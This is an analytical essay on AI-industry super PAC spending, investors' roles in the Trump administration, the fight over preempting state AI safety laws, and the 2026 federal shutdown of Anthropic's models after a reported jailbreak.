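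The network's positions on state laws also moved closer to OpenAI's in the spring of 2026. Build American AI endorsed the Illinois safety bill soon after OpenAI did, though it warned that the required audits could become "politicized or ineffective", according to Gizmodo. Leading the Future endorsed New York's RAISE Act in its final, weaker form. Another group backed by a16z opposed both laws. The network's main donors therefore seem to have wanted different things by then, so its positions don't reliably show what any one of them believed.

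### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future first targeted Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act who was running in the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Bores (2026) recalled that he learned of this in November 2025 and that three weeks later the group promised to spend at least $10 million against him. He wrote that its founders had publicly said they wanted to "make an example" of him.

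Think Big ran the first ad in December, a 42-second attack on the RAISE Act. The second, six weeks later, was about Bores's time at Palantir from 2014 to 2019. According to *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026), it accused him of making hundreds of thousands of dollars "building and selling the tech for ICE", the federal immigration enforcement agency. Think Big spent nearly $120,000 on the ad about AI law and $326,000 on the one about immigration, City & State (2026) reported.

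Bores's campaign sent Think Big a legal letter calling the second ad false and defamatory. He said he had left Palantir because of its ICE contract, and in a statement quoted by KEYT he accused the network's backers of hypocrisy, saying "They profited off of it". The charge fits Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir, better than it fits the Brockmans or a16z. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, exaggerated by calling the super PAC "sponsored by Palantir". It also wrongly claimed that the attack ads never mentioned his support for AI safety, which the first ad did.

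By June the ads were hard to avoid. Fortune (2026) reported that three of the five commercials in one break during a televised debate were about Bores. Think Big's ad said corporate interests had "bought and sold" him. The other two supported him, and one of them used a robotic voice that introduced itself as the AI super PAC "designed to destroy Alex Bores".

The two rival AI networks spent $21.3 million on Bores's candidacy, by Sledge's count. Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million of that against him, which leaves about $13 million spent by Public First in support of him. By other counts, Public First spent closer to $15 million. Bores lost on June 23, finishing second.

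The result was a strange victory for Leading the Future because the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and wanted a moratorium on building data centers. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, Nathan Calvin of Encode said Bores was polling in single digits before the super PAC attacked him and finished only a few thousand votes behind. Calvin thought the backlash had helped Bores, but he was on Bores's side, and Public First's millions must have helped too. One race can't show whether the attacks lost Bores more votes than they won him.

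The campaign is easier to understand if it was aimed mainly at other legislators. Spending $8 million to keep one new member out of a House of 435 makes little sense, but it could be good value if it deterred dozens of state legislators from writing similar bills. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reported that the group opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for a stricter RAISE Act than the one Governor Hochul signed. But Leading the Future kept attacking him after it had endorsed the final law, so an objection to the bill's wording can't explain those later attacks.

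Deterring AI safety bills would serve accelerationists as well as investors, since both would want fewer of them. It's also doubtful that the deterrence worked. On the day Bores lost, Doug Fiefia won his race for the Utah state Senate after criticizing AI super PACs in his campaign. Fiefia, a Republican, had resisted White House pressure to drop his AI transparency bill.

### Ads that left out AI

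The network's election ads often avoided AI in other races too. Dayen quoted an organizer of a rival PAC who complained about AI-funded ads on health care. The organizer wanted voters to hear that the people paying for them "don't care about your health care."

Build American AI, by contrast, advertised AI openly. It planned to spend at least $10 million on ads about federal regulation by spring 2026, and its leaders promised to highlight "the opportunities AI creates for workers and communities", according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*. The network was also linked to a campaign that paid influencers to warn about China. In June 2026, days after OpenAI had criticized fake grassroots campaigns, Build American AI admitted that one of its contractors was behind several anonymous accounts on X.

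An issue ad can build support for a policy slowly, but an election ad has to change votes within a few weeks, and a Democrat in Manhattan was more likely to be angry about deportations than about a law on safety plans. The choice of subject therefore shows what the consultants expected to persuade voters, and very little about the donors' beliefs. A donor who sincerely believed that slowing AI would lead to deaths could still have paid for an ad about ICE.

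It does suggest that the consultants didn't expect opposition to AI laws to be popular, and they were probably right. In an NBC exit poll in November, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, and voters opposed data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

The ads about ICE create one problem for the accelerationist explanation. Andreessen had described AI as a moral cause that the public should hear about, but Build American AI's messages were mainly about jobs, China and the need for one national law. Like the letters against SB 1047, the campaign did not emphasize the claim that delay kills people. The network may have judged that jobs and China would persuade more people.

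### Public First and Anthropic's money

Public First, the rival network, supports stricter rules for frontier developers. It too has one super PAC for Democrats, Jobs and Democracy, and one for Republicans, Defending Our Values. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, said it had raised $80 million by the end of June 2026 but does not disclose its donors.

*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the only donor widely known to have given the nonprofit a very large sum, gave $20 million early in 2026 and a total of $40 million by the election. Anthropic does not allow the nonprofit to spend the money on elections, but if the nonprofit uses it for educational work, it can spend more of its other donations on campaigns. Dario Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to the network.

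Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) applied the commercial explanation to both sides. It counted more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors and argued that all of them were trying to shape the rules for an industry they expect to profit from. This is a useful reminder that Leading the Future's opponents also had interests to protect. If Anthropic is worth close to $1 trillion, as the center reported, the $40 million it gave was hardly a sacrifice, at about 0.004 percent of its value.

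Anthropic could benefit commercially from safety laws, and also from Public First's campaigns themselves. A candidate who makes an issue of Brockman's donations damages OpenAI's reputation. If stricter laws are coming anyway, a company that helps elect the legislators who write them may have more influence over the details.

But Campaign Legal Center's explanation doesn't distinguish between paying to avoid regulation and paying to be regulated. Anthropic would have to obey the laws that Public First wants, and the candidates it helps elect could later support much more expensive ones. A company that only wanted to protect its profits would have had safer ways to spend $40 million. Anthropic's gift is therefore better evidence of belief than Andreessen's and Horowitz's gifts, though it is far from proof.

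The two networks are closer on preemption than their attacks on each other suggest. Brad Carson, who heads Public First Action, told CNBC that he would accept a federal law overriding state laws if it were comprehensive. Vlasto denied that Leading the Future was against state laws and cited its support for the RAISE Act. They disagree mostly about how strict the national rules should be and whether to block state laws before those rules exist.

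Some OpenAI employees also gave money to the side their president opposed. In July, a group of them said it would pool more than $200,000 for Guardrails Alliance, another super PAC that wants stronger regulation. People who listed OpenAI as their employer gave about $220,000 directly to Bores, Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, a House candidate in Colorado, according to Inc. (2026). *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) pointed out that this aligned them with a direct competitor. The sums were tiny compared with Brockman's, but the donors were helping to elect people who might impose costs on their own employer. They were also a self-selected group, like the employees who had urged Newsom to sign SB 1047.

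### The November results

By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries and one had lost. Its record was strong partly because it picked candidates who were likely to win anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, calls this the "back the winners" strategy, in which a super PAC gives modest help to favorites to earn their goodwill and improve its own win rate.

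In the general election, the network spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. It lost the three competitive races usually counted against it:

- In South Carolina's Senate race, the Republican Darline Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". The network spent about $5.2 million on Graham, including her primary, more than on any other candidate it supported. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows that Building the Future spent all of its $2.51 million on her.
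- In Montana's 1st district, the Republican Aaron Flint lost despite $590,428 from American Mission, a sum reported in Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.
- In North Carolina's 1st district, the Republican Laurie Buckhout lost to the incumbent, Don Davis. The network's $509,000 had gone toward her primary, as White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, noted, so this was barely a general-election bet at all.

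All three were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so they might have lost whatever the AI industry did. Similarly, the Democrats Public First supported won, and most of the Republicans it supported lost. In Florida's 25th district, Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who beat Scott Singer, the Republican supported by Public First. In these races, a candidate's party predicted the result much better than the source of the candidate's AI network support did.

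Wiener's victory in San Francisco is harder to attribute to the Democratic wave, because his opponent, Connie Chan, was also a Democrat. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Public First gave another $3 million in October to a super PAC supporting him. But he was already a well-known state senator for the city, so the money may not have decided that race either.

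The super PACs probably lost some of their power to frighten legislators. Crypto groups spent more than $64 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, and he won. Leading the Future received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, and an aide to Conway said Conway regretted giving to it. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. After its losses, Leading the Future promised to return in 2028.

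### What the donations reveal about motive

Four people gave $75 million, but even a sum that large doesn't show whether they acted from conviction or commercial interest, because it was small compared with what they could gain. The $50 million from a16z's founders equals about 0.06 percent of the more than $90 billion their firm manages. Brockman gave $25 million, and OpenAI was worth close to $1 trillion. If he owned 1 percent of the company, to use an illustrative figure, his stake would gain $25 million if friendlier laws raised OpenAI's value by a quarter of a percent.

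The short list of donors is harder to explain by commercial interest. As with the campaign against SB 1047, investors who gave nothing would also benefit, and other large venture firms, such as Sequoia, are missing from the network's list of top donors. Andreessen, Horowitz and Brockman may have cared more about the cause, or they may have wanted political influence for themselves. Brockman said that making AI "benefit everyone" was "the most important thing", but he and his wife also gave $25 million to Donald Trump's main super PAC in 2025, a donation that Gizmodo linked to his wish for government support for AI.

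Leading the Future's choice of candidates fits commercial interest somewhat better than accelerationist conviction. In May, it endorsed three Democrats who had all said AI needed regulation, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC endorses three Dems* (2026). In the fall, it spent $200,000 on Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. Accelerationists would not normally choose such allies, but a business group that wants access to whoever wins might. The choices may also reflect the network's stated goal of a single national law, since a candidate who wants regulation can still want it to come from Congress.

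Almost all of the $8.2 million the network spent on attacks went toward defeating Bores. It spent little or nothing against Wiener, who was running for Congress in the same year, though he was an obvious target for donors who mainly wanted to punish legislators for writing AI safety bills. The network may have thought he was too strong to beat, or it may have learned from the Bores race that its attacks could make an opponent famous.

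Brockman, who decided not to give again, is the closest example of a donor whose financial interests changed. His shares in OpenAI still gave him a reason to want lighter regulation, but his donations had begun to upset the people the company depended on. Stopping made sense if he was protecting his investment. Someone who thought the super PAC was essential to humanity's future would have had more reason to keep giving despite the complaints, unless he had concluded, as Altman did, that the money was doing no good.

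## Technology investors in government and the push to override state laws

Working through the White House, where technology investors had held office since January 2025, was a faster way to stop state AI laws than winning elections.

### The investors who took office

David Sacks, a former PayPal executive who founded the venture firm Craft Ventures, became President Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, usually called the "AI czar." Sriram Krishnan left his partnership at a16z to become a senior policy adviser on AI. Michael Kratsios, who had worked for the investor Peter Thiel and then for the data company Scale AI, became director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

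Marc Andreessen took no full-time post. He had given $2.5 million to a super PAC supporting Trump in 2024, according to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, and after the election he said he was spending about half his time at Trump's Florida club. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) reported that when considering moves on AI, senior White House officials and Republican congressional aides regularly called his firm, a16z, before anyone else outside government. They usually spoke to Collin McCune, the lobbyist who had criticized SB 53. In March 2026 Trump appointed Andreessen, Mark Zuckerberg and 11 others to a council of outside science advisers that can only give advice, according to the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026).

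Of the three investors, only Kratsios still appears to hold a full-time government post. Sacks stepped down as AI czar on March 26, 2026, and became co-chair of the same council with Kratsios. Krishnan left at the end of June to start an AI policy institution outside government (Constantin (2026), in *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*). In October Trump named Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence and a former Wall Street lawyer, as AI czar. Clayton will also lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Duster (2026), in *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*).

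### Sacks's investments

Federal criminal law generally forbids officials from working on matters that affect their own finances. To comply, an official can sell the conflicting investments, stay out of the matter, or get a waiver. Sacks sold investments and got a waiver.

David Sacks and Craft Ventures sold more than $200 million in cryptocurrency holdings, at least $85 million of it his own, according to Weiss (2025), *U.S. crypto czar’s $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood*. On March 5, 2025, the White House waived any remaining conflict he had over "particular matters of general applicability" in that industry, a phrase quoted in The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*. The phrase means rules that affect a whole industry, as opposed to a contract or lawsuit involving one company. The White House also gave him a waiver for AI. He sold his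 shares in Amazon, Meta and xAI, but he and Craft kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to The Public's Radio.

A New York Times investigation of these holdings, published in November 2025, found that Sacks had positioned himself "to profit from Mr. Trump's directives" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). The newspaper's evidence included an AI summit that his media company helped host, with Trump as the main speaker, and his efforts to remove obstacles for AI companies. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, said Sacks had received "sham ethics waivers." She compared them to a presidential pardon issued in advance, Michigan Public (2025) reported.

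Sacks replied that the Times had spent months on accusations it could not support, and his lawyers accused it of ignoring the ethics guidance he had received (The Block's *White House AI and crypto czar David Sacks* (2025)). Dozens of friends in the industry defended him on X. The two sides were partly addressing different questions, because a waiver can make an official's conduct legal without removing his reason to favor his own investments.

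Sacks sold his shares in Meta and xAI, two companies likely to have duties under state safety laws, and kept fighting those laws. Because his position did not change when his stake did, the sales are slight evidence that he acted from conviction. They would be much stronger evidence if he had not kept hundreds of other investments and a venture firm to return to. As a part-time official he could serve no more than 130 days a year, a limit Senator Warren's office (2025) suspected him of exceeding, so he always knew he would soon be an investor again.

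### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans made the first and most sweeping attempt to override state laws. They added a clause to their budget bill that barred states for ten years from enforcing almost any law regulating AI models or automated decisions. The House passed the bill by one vote.

The clause contained no federal safety rules to replace those of the states. Its length also mattered because the technology was changing quickly. If the computing power used to train leading models had kept growing 4.1-fold a year, the rate a16z cited in 2024, training a leading model at the end of the moratorium would have taken more than a million times as much computing power as at the beginning.

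Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta urged the Senate to keep the ban on state AI laws, the Financial Times reported in June 2025, and a16z supported it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick publicly endorsed it. Anthropic opposed it, as did 40 state attorneys general and many Republican governors, who objected to losing their states' powers.

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the ban's main sponsor in the Senate, rewrote it as a condition for receiving federal broadband money. He then agreed with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee to shorten it to five years and exempt laws that protect children or performers' voices and likenesses. Blackburn, whose state has many musicians, decided within days that the exemptions were too weak. Without her support the deal collapsed, and on July 1 the Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1. Many of the clause's supporters joined the majority once they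 knew they had lost, so the count overstates the opposition.

### The executive order of December 2025

In the fall Republican leaders tried to attach a similar ban to the annual defense bill and failed again. Trump then acted without Congress. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the one he signed on December 11 applied pressure in other ways:

- The attorney general had to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws in court, for example on the ground that they interfere with trade between states.
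- The Commerce Department had to list state AI laws it considered onerous, and states on the list could lose some of their federal broadband money.
- Sacks and Kratsios had to draft a proposal for Congress to override state laws. It was to spare laws on child safety, data centers and the states' own purchases of AI.

The order also told officials to consult Sacks on most of these tasks. Sacks, an investor with stakes in hundreds of technology companies, therefore helped choose which state laws the federal government would challenge. This is a more direct conflict of interest than any in the 2024 campaign.

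The argument about interstate trade is the same one a16z made against SB 1047, and the Supreme Court's ruling on pork weakens it here too. The threats did not stop state legislators. New York finished amending the RAISE Act three months after Trump signed the order, and Illinois passed its audit requirement that summer.

### Proposals for a federal law

Six days after the order, a16z published its own outline of a federal AI law. Congress would govern how companies develop models, and states would police harmful uses within their borders. Developers would have to publish basic facts about their models, such as their intended uses, and federal agencies would measure risks to national security. The outline is evidence against the charge that the firm wanted no rules. But the duties on developers would have been very light, and a16z had wanted this division between federal and state authority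 since 2024.

The White House sent Congress its proposal in March 2026. It asked legislators to rely on existing agencies for AI standards rather than create a new regulator, according to a summary by Particle News. By then the politics were changing. In April, Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and the company limited access to selected organizations. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* judged that accelerationists were losing influence in Washington and that a moratorium on state laws had become even less likely to pass.

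Later drafts included more concessions in exchange for overriding state laws. The Obernolte-Trahan draft of June shortened the override to three years, and the Senate draft of September added a federal power to block unsafe models.

Anthropic had been circulating its own bill, which Politico published on October 16. The Next Web reported that the bill would override some state laws, require no license for evaluators, and let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered the proposal weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic admitted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

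This draft shows that Anthropic would also give up state laws in exchange for a federal one, on terms that suited it. The draft's limit on blocking models closely resembles the limit on early enforcement that Anthropic had requested for SB 1047. By October 2026, Anthropic had a new reason to want a judge involved, because the government had just shut down two of its products without one.

### The reasons they gave

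Supporters of preemption complained most often about a patchwork of state laws. The December order warned that 50 different sets of rules would be especially hard on startups. It also claimed that some state laws would force bias into AI models, a charge aimed mainly at anti-discrimination laws rather than safety bills.

Someone worried only about the patchwork of state laws should accept any uniform law, even a strict one, and should not want to abolish state rules until it exists. The 2025 moratorium does not fit that concern, because it would have made the rules uniform by leaving almost none. Supporters could reply that Congress would have had ten years to write a law, but with the state laws suspended, companies would have had little reason to want one.

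The argument about China was also central. Sacks thinks the race for advanced AI may be a matter of national survival and that regulation would make the United States fall behind, according to Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*. Yet he also helped negotiate the deal that let Nvidia sell AI chips to China, the Revolving Door Project noted. He has argued that it is better for other countries to depend on American technology than to develop their own. That position is coherent, though it always favored American companies selling more. Anthropic, which also appealed to national security, wanted stricter limits on chip exports to China (Fortune, 2025).

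Claims about humanity's future appeared mainly in general technology policy documents. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which Krishnan helped to write, predicted new medicines, new materials and a golden age of "human flourishing." Trump's 2024 platform had used the same phrase when it promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI. The plan also connected this vision to the fight over state laws by recommending that federal AI money be steered away from states with burdensome AI rules. The preemption order focused on compliance costs, foreign rivals and the Constitution. Like the letters against SB 1047, it did not argue that delay would cause deaths.

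### How Washington came to control the release of models

These disputes are weak evidence of whether opponents acted from conviction or commercial interest. Better evidence comes from the summer of 2026, when the federal government, run by a president many of these investors had supported, restricted AI models more severely than SB 1047 would have.

A draft executive order would have let companies voluntarily give national security agencies their most advanced models for testing up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI indicated support. Trump postponed the signing on May 21, when executives were already on their way to the ceremony. Sacks, Elon Musk and Zuckerberg had called him to object, according to press accounts that Kahn cited. Sacks had reportedly told officials earlier that week that he would not oppose the plan, but he then warned Trump that voluntary testing would become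 a de facto licensing system and that a later administration could easily make it mandatory.

This was what a consistent accelerationist would say. Musk's call is more surprising, because he had supported SB 1047 even though it would likely have hurt his own company. He may have objected to giving intelligence agencies an early look at models rather than to safety duties themselves. Still, his call makes his 2024 support for the bill somewhat weaker evidence of a settled belief in regulation.

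The delay lasted about two weeks. In early June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which shortened the early-access period to 30 days. The order called the arrangement voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Just Security pointed out that Trump could not have lawfully created such a requirement without authority from an existing statute.

The Commerce Department soon relied on such a statute, the export control law. On June 12, a few days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Lutnick ordered the company to keep both models from all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not tell which customers were foreign nationals, so it had to shut the models down for everyone.

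The immediate cause of the shutdown was a jailbreak, a way of wording requests to bypass a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found one in Fable 5, and Amazon told the government. Anthropic answered that the technique had exposed only minor, known flaws. Techdirt's *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models* quoted Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had read the report, as calling the shutdown "a complete overreaction."

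Two weeks later the government asked OpenAI to hold back the wide release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI complied (Kahn, 2026, *At the heart of Anthropic's clashes with the U.S. government*). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Anthropic on June 30, and the models returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on safety measures for current and future models and to report malicious use. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls "should circumstances change", according to the Economic Security Project.

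In August the administration reportedly finished the detailed early-access framework but kept it secret. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, called it voluntary "in name only." In *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for Lawfare, Conner (2026) also described the result as de facto licensing and noted that the public still could not tell which models the framework covered.

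| | SB 1047 | Federal controls of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could stop a model | A court, at the attorney general's request | The Commerce Department, by letter |
| Standard | Violation of duties written in the law | None published |
| Models affected | Those above the bill's thresholds | Whichever ones the government named |
| Time allowed to prepare | Until 2025 for most duties | None |

### What Sacks said

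Three weeks after warning Trump about licensing by stealth, Sacks defended the shutdown. He wrote on X that a "credible trusted partner" had shown the government how to get around Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had downplayed the problem. *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* quotes him as saying that the government therefore acted "reluctantly." He also accused the company of having "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety."

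Techdirt contrasted this with Sacks's view of Biden's order, which he said had "hamstrung American AI companies", although the order never came close to withdrawing a model. The column is openly hostile to Sacks, but the contrast is fair. His own position in May provides a sharper contrast, since he objected to a voluntary test then and later accepted a compulsory ban.

The two can be reconciled if Sacks believes that developers are responsible for safety and that the government should step in only when one of them ignores a specific, demonstrated fault. He said in September that safety was up to the developers and that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. A reproduced jailbreak is also better evidence of danger than a forecast. This defense would be more convincing if he had asked for a published standard or a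 hearing, or if the target had not been Anthropic, which he had accused the previous October of seeking regulatory capture.

His reaction is therefore evidence that he did not apply accelerationism to everyone. It does not show that he was protecting his investments, since he had sold his shares in xAI, the rival most likely to gain, and nobody has shown that his other holdings profited from the shutdown. Loyalty to Trump or dislike of Anthropic would explain his reaction at least as well.

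### What a16z and Leading the Future said

Andreessen and Horowitz had good reason to speak up about AI policy. In July 2024 they cited it as one reason for supporting Trump, and said they had confirmed over dinner with him that he would repeal Biden's order. A month later their firm warned that under SB 1047, startups could lose access to a model they had built on if its developer had to shut it down. That happened in June 2026, when business customers lost access to Fable overnight, with no court involved.

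Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* looked for a response from the two men and found "crickets." This was one columnist looking mostly for signs that they regretted supporting Trump, so the search could have missed a brief comment or a remark by another partner. But the firm ran no public campaign like its earlier one against SB 1047. Leading the Future does not seem to have objected publicly either. At the time, it was spending heavily to defeat Alex Bores, whose original bill would also have kept some models off the market.

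Other people with similar views did object. Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047 and later worked on the AI Action Plan in the White House, wrote that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a model approved. He expected officials to refuse every request until they had a standard. In July, Fortune quoted Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, calling Washington's policy "regulation without transparent or complete rules." Meta was reportedly the only leading American developer that refused to let the government vet its models in advance. Its refusal was consistent with both Zuckerberg's objection in May and the company's interest.

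### Reasons for staying quiet

Fear is the most obvious innocent explanation. Industry representatives told Politico that they were wary of pressing the White House for answers in case it hit them with export controls next. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) quotes one adviser to the leading labs describing them as "walking on eggshells". A venture firm is exposed to export controls only through the companies it owns. Fear is less convincing as a complete explanation, because a trade group representing leading AI companies complained on the record about one-off decisions, and a firm as powerful as a16z could have safely done the same.

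The firm's partners may have objected in private. Officials called McCune first, so he had little need to write an open letter, and he might have lost that access by speaking publicly. In Sacramento in 2024, the firm had no such contacts and had to make its case in public. If this is right, the firm stayed silent because its tactics had changed, and its silence is not evidence of what its partners believed.

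They may also have thought the facts had changed. Horowitz said in 2024 that "when things start happening that do need regulation, then we should regulate them." A model that finds security flaws better than most experts could qualify. The firm had accepted a federal role in measuring national security risks, although that is a much smaller power than ordering a company to withdraw its products. The shutdown also lasted only 18 days, while a state law might last for decades. Many people in the industry probably expected the government to back down.

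Commercial interest seems to explain only part of why Andreessen and Horowitz apparently stayed silent when the government closed Anthropic's best product. Their firm, a16z, had invested in two of Anthropic's competitors, OpenAI and Musk's AI business, and an investor has no financial reason to protest when a rival's product is closed. But some of a16z's startups depended on Anthropic's models, and after two weeks the government restricted OpenAI as well. A firm that thought only of its portfolio should have complained by then. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, warned that what he called an almost complete moratorium on new releases would soon hurt companies' profits.

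Techdirt offered access to power as another motive. It cited the 2024 podcast in which Andreessen and Horowitz complained that Biden would not meet them and described their three-hour dinner with Trump. The investor Jason Calacanis, who co-hosts a podcast with Sacks, later said that technology executives had turned on Biden because he "didn't return their calls." Calacanis was describing Silicon Valley in general and said he was not giving his own opinion, so his remark is weak evidence about any one firm. Still, the motive fits the events of June better than a concern for next quarter's returns. A firm might accept one bad decision to keep its influence over future ones, and that influence is worth money in the long run.

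The silence is hardest to reconcile with the view Andreessen published in 2023, that slowing AI lets people die. On that view, people die whether California or the federal government orders the slowdown, and whether the model belongs to a friend or a rival. Someone who firmly held this view would be expected to protest publicly, though they might have kept quiet for tactical reasons. Those who did protest, such as Ball, made a narrower argument about clear rules.

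### After the November elections

Preemption is now harder to pass in Congress. Republicans tried to pass the moratorium with only their own votes in 2025 and failed. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, so any bill to override state laws will need their support as well as Trump's signature, and they are likely to ask for real duties on developers in return.

The president has not changed his public position. CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"* reports that in September he called the idea that superintelligence threatens human existence a hoax and promised not to let AI development slow down. But his government still has informal power over the release of new models. It became less clear who was responsible for that power when Susie Wiles, the chief of staff who had coordinated AI policy for eight months, left the White House, according to The Information's *White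 House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*.

Sacks can still influence the outcome. Three days after the election, Hashim (2026) reported in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm* that two of the three directors of Innovation Council Action, a political group that wants to remove "red tape" from AI, are senior executives at Sacks's firm, Craft Ventures. The third appears to be a fundraiser for Vice President JD Vance. State laws remain in force for now, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January, when the new Congress meets.
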